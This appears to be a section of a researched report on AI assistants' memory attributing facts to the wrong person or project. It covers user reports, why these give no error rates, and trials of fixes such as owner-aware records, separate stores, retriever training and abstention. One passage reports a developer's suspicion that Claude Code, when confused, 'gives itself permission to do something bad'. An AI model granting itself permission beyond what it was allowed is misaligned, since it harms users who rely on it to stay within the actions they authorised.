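Venkatachary writes that Google saw Gemini confuse people's interests during testing, and that shared household accounts on services such as YouTube can contribute. On a shared account, someone other than the account holder may have chosen a video. Google gives no rates for these errors.

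OpenAI has said more about memories going out of date than about memories that mix up people or projects. In its June 2026 announcement, the company admits that saved memories tend to go stale and eventually become incorrect or irrelevant. The technology news site Thurrott also quotes it as saying that saved memories could contradict one another. OpenAI evaluates the new system on whether it carries useful context forward, follows preferences and stays current. None of these criteria specifically covers mixing up people or projects.

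AESOP Academy (2026) reports that OpenAI's score for factual recall rose from 67.9 percent for the 2025 system to 82.8 percent for the new one. These figures are secondhand and don't break down the failures by type.

Users who notice a mistake can correct it, but some corrections do less than they appear to. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" makes the system less likely to bring up a piece of information but, according to OpenAI, does not delete the chat, file or email it came from.

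### Whether project-only memory helps

OpenAI's training site, OpenAI Academy, presents project-only memory as a way to avoid "context spillover from other work". Willison welcomed the setting in *ChatGPT release notes* in August 2025, after asking for more control over which old conversations ChatGPT considers. OpenAI does not appear to have published a test of how much the setting reduces errors.

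This design should prevent some misattribution errors. If Carrigan had kept the earlier book in a project with this setting, a chat outside the project could not have drawn on it. The setting would not separate two drafts of the same book kept in one project. It also blocks information from outside the project that the user may need, so a fair test would have to count omissions as well as answers that draw on the wrong project.

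### Why these accounts give no error rate

Case reports can establish that an error happens, but not how often, because users report only what they notice. Suppose an assistant discusses the wrong book 1,000 times and gives the wrong colleague's meeting time 1,000 times. If 90 percent of users notice the wrong book, 10 percent notice the wrong time, and one in 100 of those who notice writes about it publicly, there will be nine reports about books and one about meetings.

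Dwyer suspects that people notice the confusion in Claude Code only when the agent "gives itself permission to do something bad". Errors with milder consequences could easily go unnoticed. Users can also mistake the errors they do notice for something else. For example, without remembering the month-old conversation, Carrigan would probably have kept calling the wrong book a hallucination.

The number of conversations behind these reports is unknown too. ChatGPT alone has hundreds of millions of users, so a few dozen complaints could reflect a very rare error or a fairly common one. Publicity can also increase the number of reports even if the assistant hasn't changed. Dwyer's April article reached the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and brought in at least one new example.

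Donated histories are a better starting point because researchers can count the entries and sample them at random. They could then ask donors whether each sampled entry is true of them and, if not, whether it is true of someone else. If six of 300 entries belonged to another person, the estimated rate would be 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 4.3 percent. The interval would be wider if most of the errors came from a few donors. This rate would apply to stored entries, some of which might never be used in an answer.

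## Trials of fixes through training and system design

Besides limiting memory by project, researchers have tried changing the memory system itself. Some fixes change the writer, which turns conversations into stored records, while others change the retriever or the model that generates the answer. In most trials, researchers reported only overall accuracy, which can rise even if misattribution doesn't fall.

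### A writer that keeps the original messages

SpeakerMem-R1, the group-chat system by Zheng and colleagues, stores each conversation in two tracks. One track holds every message word for word, with its speaker, time and channel. The other holds short records that a language model derives from the messages. Each record includes its source, its owner and a link to the supporting messages.

When Priya reports Alex Chen's new standup time, the first track keeps her message under her name. If the writer files the derived record under the wrong Alex, a search of the original messages can still find what Priya wrote.

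A derived record can also belong to the whole group. When Tom announces that everyone has agreed on a Friday release, the writer should record this as a group decision with Tom as its source, not as Tom's preference.

For each new piece of information, the writer can add a record, update an existing one or do nothing. An update keeps the old record, marks it as superseded and links it to a new one. The assistant uses the newest record in the chain to answer a question about the current standup time, and all of the records to answer a question about how the time has changed.

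This makes a false merge less destructive but doesn't prevent one. If the writer updates the wrong record, Alex Chen's 10:45 becomes the other Alex's current time, although the replaced 11:15 stays in the chain. The design can also name the wrong source, because a new record inherits the source of the one it replaces. If Priya reported the 9:30 standup and Tom reported its move to 10:45, the source field for 10:45 will name Priya. Someone could find the mistake by following the link to Tom's message.

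To answer a question, the system makes a separate row for each person the question concerns and fills it with records that person owns. If there are none, it looks for messages the person wrote. If that also fails, it leaves the row empty to show the answering model that information about this person is missing.

### Rewarding the writer for each person's records

Large language models can do this writing from instructions alone, but they are expensive to run on every message. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained a small model, with 3 billion parameters, to do it. They first used supervised training, in which the model learned to imitate example records. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model processed the same conversation eight times and training favored the choices that earned higher rewards.

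Part of the reward compares the model's records with a reference set, one owner at a time. A record can match a reference record only if it has the same owner, source and type, and similar wording. In simplified notation:

owner's score = 2 × total similarity of matched records / (records written + records in the reference)

Suppose the reference has one record for each Alex, and the writer files both under the other Alex. Alex Chen's score is 0, because nothing is filed under his name. The other Alex's score is 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67, because one of the two records belongs to Alex Chen. A comparison that ignored owners would give the writer a perfect score.

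The owners' scores are then combined:

combined score = 0.8 × mean score + 0.2 × lowest score

If three owners score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the mean is 0.70 and the combined score is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. If all three score 0.7, the mean is still 0.70, but the combined score rises to 0.56 + 0.14 = 0.70. The second term therefore discourages the writer from neglecting someone who rarely speaks.

The lowest owner's score has little influence on the total reward, however. It makes up 20 percent of the combined score, which in turn makes up 80 percent of the memory reward. The memory reward has a weight of 0.45 in the total, and the rest depends on whether the output is valid and how much the derived records improve answers. The lowest owner's score thus has a weight of 0.45 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 7 percent. The difference between combined scores of 0.62 and 0.70 changes the total reward by only 0.03.

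The reference records are also imperfect. A larger model wrote the records for ten of the 15 training conversations, so the small model could earn a reward for copying the larger one's attribution errors. Only 20 of the 452 reference actions were updates, and 17 of those came from conversations the researchers wrote by hand.

### What the training improved

Zheng and colleagues tested three writers on 305 questions about ten group chats held out from training. Retrieval and answering were the same for all three, and each score is the average of three runs.

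| Writer | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, supervised training | 175 | 57.4% |
| Small model, after reinforcement learning | 208 | 68.2% |
| Large model following instructions | 218 | 71.5% |

Reinforcement learning closed about three quarters of the gap in overall accuracy between the small model and the large one. But the test didn't classify the wrong answers, so the small model may have learned to attach facts to the right people, or just to save more facts. The trial also didn't include a comparison with a reward that left out the lowest owner's score, so it's unclear whether that term helped.

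Giving the answering model 20 original messages instead of 10, a much simpler change, had an effect of similar size. It raised accuracy from 64.3 to 73.1 percent in a separate test on the same 305 questions, with slightly different search settings and no small writer.

They also tested the full system with parts removed, using a large model as the writer. The table shows accuracy on three tests of group conversations. The first row gives the better result from two versions, one with an optional second search and one without.

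| Part removed | SocialMemBench | GroupMemBench | EverMemBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.2% | 47.9% | 61.9% |
| Original messages | 42.6% | 33.2% | 38.3% |
| All derived records | 54.8% | 42.0% | 48.9% |
| Derived records about individuals | 63.7% | 41.1% | 54.9% |
| Derived records about the group | 65.4% | 43.2% | 55.9% |

Removing the original messages hurt performance the most on every test, which is good evidence for keeping them, whatever else a system stores. The derived records also helped, but none of these comparisons removed only the records' source and owner fields, and none let updates overwrite old values.

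The evidence for SpeakerMem-R1's update design is mixed on questions about changed facts. The system answered 33.6 percent of these questions correctly on GroupMemBench, compared with 23.4 percent for keyword search. On EverMemBench it scored 80.2 percent, while a rival system, EverOS, scored 84.7 percent.

### Attribution scores and what the system gave up

SocialMemBench's 80 speaker questions come closest to measuring misattribution directly. SpeakerMem-R1 got 90 percent of them right without the second search and 80 percent with it. A-Mem also scored 80 percent, and a model that read the whole conversation scored 73.8 percent. With a different language model throughout, SpeakerMem-R1 scored 83.8 percent, one question more than the 82.5 percent from reading the whole conversation.

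These questions, like those in Owolabi's comparison, are about who spoke, so they provide little evidence of whether the owner field works. A better test would use questions about facts that one person supplied about another, such as Alex Chen's standup time as reported by Priya.

SpeakerMem-R1 was also worse than keyword search at declining GroupMemBench questions that had no answer in the chat. It correctly declined 73.4 percent of them, against 89.9 percent for keyword search. It answered more of the answerable questions correctly, about 42 percent against 34 percent. The wrong replies to unanswerable questions could be inventions or other people's facts, and the results don't separate the two. With the second language model, keyword search did better overall on GroupMemBench, by 46.2 to 42.7 percent.

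SpeakerMem-R1 processed about 9,700 tokens per question for writing and answering combined, compared with 1,300 for keyword search and 14,900 for Mem0. Mem0 received messages in smaller batches, which increased its token use.

Zheng and colleagues say that the design assumes a reliable member list and reliable speaker attribution, and that aliases and changes in membership remain difficult. A group chat normally supplies the speaker's name, but a pasted email thread or a shared account may not. If the member list has a single entry for both Alexes, the writer could score perfectly for every owner while mixing the two up.

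### Separate stores for different kinds of memory

*MemGuard* describes a system that changes both the writer and the retriever, but it separates memories by type instead of by person. The writer splits a conversation into small pieces and puts each into one of three stores, which hold lasting facts, events, and rules for the assistant's behavior. A new memory can replace an old one only in the same store. Links connect related memories across stores, and a language model sets how much to retrieve from each store for each question.

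One case that motivates the design resembles misattribution. A user's friend takes ibuprofen for a headache and feels better. If the system records this as a general fact about ibuprofen, it may later recommend the drug to the user and overlook a stored warning for people with asthma. Recording the friend's experience as an event makes that mistake less likely.

But the two Alexes' standup times are the same type of memory, so separating memories by type would still put both in the same store. The system's developers did not measure wrong-person errors, and their detailed list of error types doesn't include them.

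On the HaluMem test, 89.5 percent of the memories that the system saved were accurate, compared with 61.9 percent for the best rival. However, the systems used different language models, and so did the graders. When the developers repeated the test on a fifth of the data with the rivals' model, the figure was 74.5 percent, which reduced the lead by more than half.

The system kept better records but did not give the best answers on HaluMem. It answered 59.5 percent of the questions correctly, while MemOS answered 67.2 percent with a model that the developers consider stronger. The gains were clearer on LoCoMo questions that had no supported answer, where the system scored 89.5 percent and A-Mem scored 68.8 percent with the same model.

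Separate stores can also make it harder to combine facts that belong together. The developers showed this by adding the parts of their design one at a time, on a test called PerLTQA:

| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One shared store | 76.3% |
| Separate stores | 69.7% |
| Separate stores, with retrieval divided by type | 74.2% |
| The same, with links between stores | 79.4% |

The separate stores did more harm than good until the system could choose among them and follow links between them. Giving each person a separate store would carry the same risk, because a question about a meeting between Alex Chen and Priya may need facts from both stores.

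Writing memories was also slower, with ten taking 17.8 seconds on average, compared with about 0.2 seconds for MemOS. The delay may not matter if the writing happens in the background, but a user who corrects a standup time and immediately asks about it could still get the old time.

### Retrieval that takes the user into account

A retriever can also use what it knows about the user to rank memories. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User-Aware Recall*, summarize each user's interests, habits and relationships in a profile. Their system then gives every detailed memory a score:

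score = 0.8 × match with the question + 0.2 × match with the profile + bonus

The bonus is 0.05 for each of three features, such as tense, that the question and the memory share.

This kind of awareness concerns the person asking, who may not be the person the question is about. Suppose a user who loves jazz asks which concert her brother wants to see. One stored memory records that he wants to see a metal band, and another records that she wants to see a jazz trio. The brother's memory matches the question at 0.70 and her profile at 0.20, while hers matches them at 0.65 and 0.60. With weights of 0.8 for the question and 0.2 for the profile, and no bonus, the brother's memory scores 0.56 + 0.04 = 0.60 and hers scores 0.52 + 0.12 = 0.64. Including the profile therefore ranks her preference above her brother's, even though the question is about him.

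Jiang and colleagues did not test for misattribution errors. They measured token-level F1, which is based on how many words an answer shares with the correct one. On LoCoMo, the full system scored 43.2 out of 100, and removing the profile lowered the score to 40.8. They removed it from both the ranking and the answering model's prompt, so the drop may not come from retrieval. In a separate check, the profile helped the system find more of the evidence when it retrieved many memories, but made little difference when it retrieved only a few.

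F1 is also a poor measure of misattribution, because a misattributed answer can score higher than a correct one. If the correct answer is "Alex Chen's standup is at 10:45" and the assistant gives the same sentence with 11:15, five of the six words match and F1 is 0.83. If the assistant correctly answers only "10:45", F1 is 0.29.

The system also trains a model to reword questions before the search. Most of the reward depends on finding the messages that contain the evidence and excluding others. This should discourage the model from retrieving another person's facts, but only as much as it discourages retrieving any other irrelevant message. Without this training, the F1 score was 41.3. The method needs training questions with the correct evidence marked, which real users' histories rarely have.

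In one example, the full system avoided a misattribution between two events at different times. When asked which cause a charity tournament in May 2022 had raised money for, the system using only its detailed memories named a children's hospital, which was linked to an event that October. The full system correctly named a dog shelter. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many errors of this kind the system fixed or introduced.

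The paper also acknowledges that its system treats each user independently and doesn't capture relationships among users. The system therefore offers no direct solution for an assistant that a whole team shares.

### Training a retriever on near misses

In *HiNS*, Tian, Wong and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever on examples that closely resemble wrong-person errors. The retriever is an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. During training, the model learns to place a question nearer to a relevant message than to irrelevant ones.

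For each question and relevant message, they chose 15 irrelevant messages. About 30 percent were on the same topic in the same conversation but came from the other speaker. For a question about Alex Chen's standup, for example, one of these could be a message in which someone else mentions their own standup. Another 30 percent came from the same conversation but were mostly about other topics, and 40 percent came from different conversations.

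Training the retriever on the full mixture raised the average F1 score on LoCoMo from 46.7 to 50.0 in one memory system and from 22.5 to 24.5 in Mem0. But training on near misses alone lowered Mem0's score slightly, to 22.3. The published table doesn't include training without the near misses, so it doesn't show whether they contributed to the mixture's gain.

The method might also train the retriever to confuse who said something with whom it is about. Tian and colleagues chose near misses by speaker, and the messages they marked as relevant came mainly from the person in the question. A retriever trained this way could learn to favor Alex Chen's own messages for questions about him, and so rank Priya's message about his new standup time too low.

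They didn't count how often the retriever returned a fact about the wrong person, before or after training. The simpler participant filter and identity score have better evidence on this point, because Deng and Sinchaisri counted the values in the memory block that belonged to other people.

### Training a model to cite its source

Researchers were training models to keep track of sources before most of these memory systems existed. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa and colleagues gave each training document an identifier and taught a model to associate that identifier with the document's facts. They then trained the model to cite the right identifier when it answered a question. On synthetic data, the method worked and did little damage to the model's general ability to predict text, but it depended on showing the model varied versions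 of the documents.

That method was for facts a model learns in training and stores in its parameters. An assistant's memory block contains facts as text, so the software can put a reference next to each one. The model still has to use the right reference, and a citation identifies where a fact came from, not whom it is about. An assistant could correctly cite Priya's message about both standups and still give Alex Chen the other Alex's time, though the citation would let the user check.

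### Declining when the fact belongs to someone else

Some systems tell the answering model to decline unless the retrieved records support an answer. *REMORA* (2026) describes a voice assistant for personal memories that does this and also declines if the records don't logically support the answer the model has written. The developers note that instructing the model is a weaker safeguard than a minimum retrieval score, which would not rely on the model's judgment.

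The check would stop the assistant from inventing 2:00 as a standup time. It would also stop a misattributed answer if the record clearly labels 11:15 as the other Alex's standup. But if the writer saved only "Alex's standup is at 11:15", the record supports the wrong answer, and the check will let it through.

Training can also teach a model to abstain. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a group of open models, developers generated factual questions from public sources, had a model attempt each one four times with the option to decline, and kept suitable examples of both answering and declining for training. These questions test whether a model knows a public fact. A question about someone's standup time poses a different problem, because the model may have a clear, relevant-looking value in its context that belongs to another person.

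In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) built a test for that problem. In one example, the system stores an essay that mentions that Yuki Tanaka can't eat shellfish. The question is whether Noah Brooks eats shellfish, and the correct response is that the assistant has no information about him. About half of the 300 questions name the wrong person in this way. The rest can be answered from the essay, so a model that always declines would fail them.

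The same format could provide training examples. Each stored fact would have two questions, one about the person it describes and one about someone for whom that detail is missing. Some examples should use people with the same first name, because two people called Alex are much harder to tell apart than Yuki and Noah.

When diagnosing errors, Garg and colleagues count a fact as stored even if the system has attached it to the wrong person, and they blame any loss of important detail on the summary. Measuring misattribution would require a separate count of facts attached to the wrong person. Across all their tests, they found that a stronger language model brought little improvement and sometimes made the results worse. Improving the answering model may not help much if the stored records are faulty.

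### Asking which person the user means

When a request could refer to two people, the assistant can ask which one the user means. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes the closest training trial, in which a small model was trained to ask questions that reveal a user's preferences. Its score on a measure of word overlap with reference text rose from 0.40 to 0.68. The trial used simulated users and didn't include questions about which person someone meant.

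Asking has a cost even when it works perfectly. Suppose that the likelier Alex is the right one 88 percent of the time. If the assistant asks on 100 such occasions, it prevents 12 wrong answers and interrupts the user 88 times for nothing. On average, asking is worthwhile if:

cost of a wrong answer × 0.12 > cost of a question

Asking is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than about eight times as bad as the interruption. That may well be true when the assistant is about to send a calendar invitation, but not when it is suggesting the next few words of a draft. Because a model that always asks would never choose the wrong Alex, a trial should report unnecessary questions as well as wrong answers prevented.

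### Keeping another model's memory apart

*Mine or Yours?* (2026) measured misattribution directly, although in an unusual setting. One language model received another's internal memory as activations instead of text, then had to identify its own assignment. When the two memories occupied the same positions in its input, a Qwen model gave its partner's assignment as its own 96.0 percent of the time.

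The researchers moved the partner's memory to separate positions without retraining the model, and the rate fell to 36.9 percent. The share of the model's attention that went to the partner's memory fell only from 46.0 to 42.6 percent, so the rate did not fall simply because the model stopped attending to that memory.

The move ended the overlap but also put the partner's memory farther from the question, and the experiment couldn't separate the two effects. Assistants that read their memories as text don't have this overlap, because each word has its own position in the prompt. Even with separate positions, the model in this experiment still claimed its partner's assignment in more than a third of cases.
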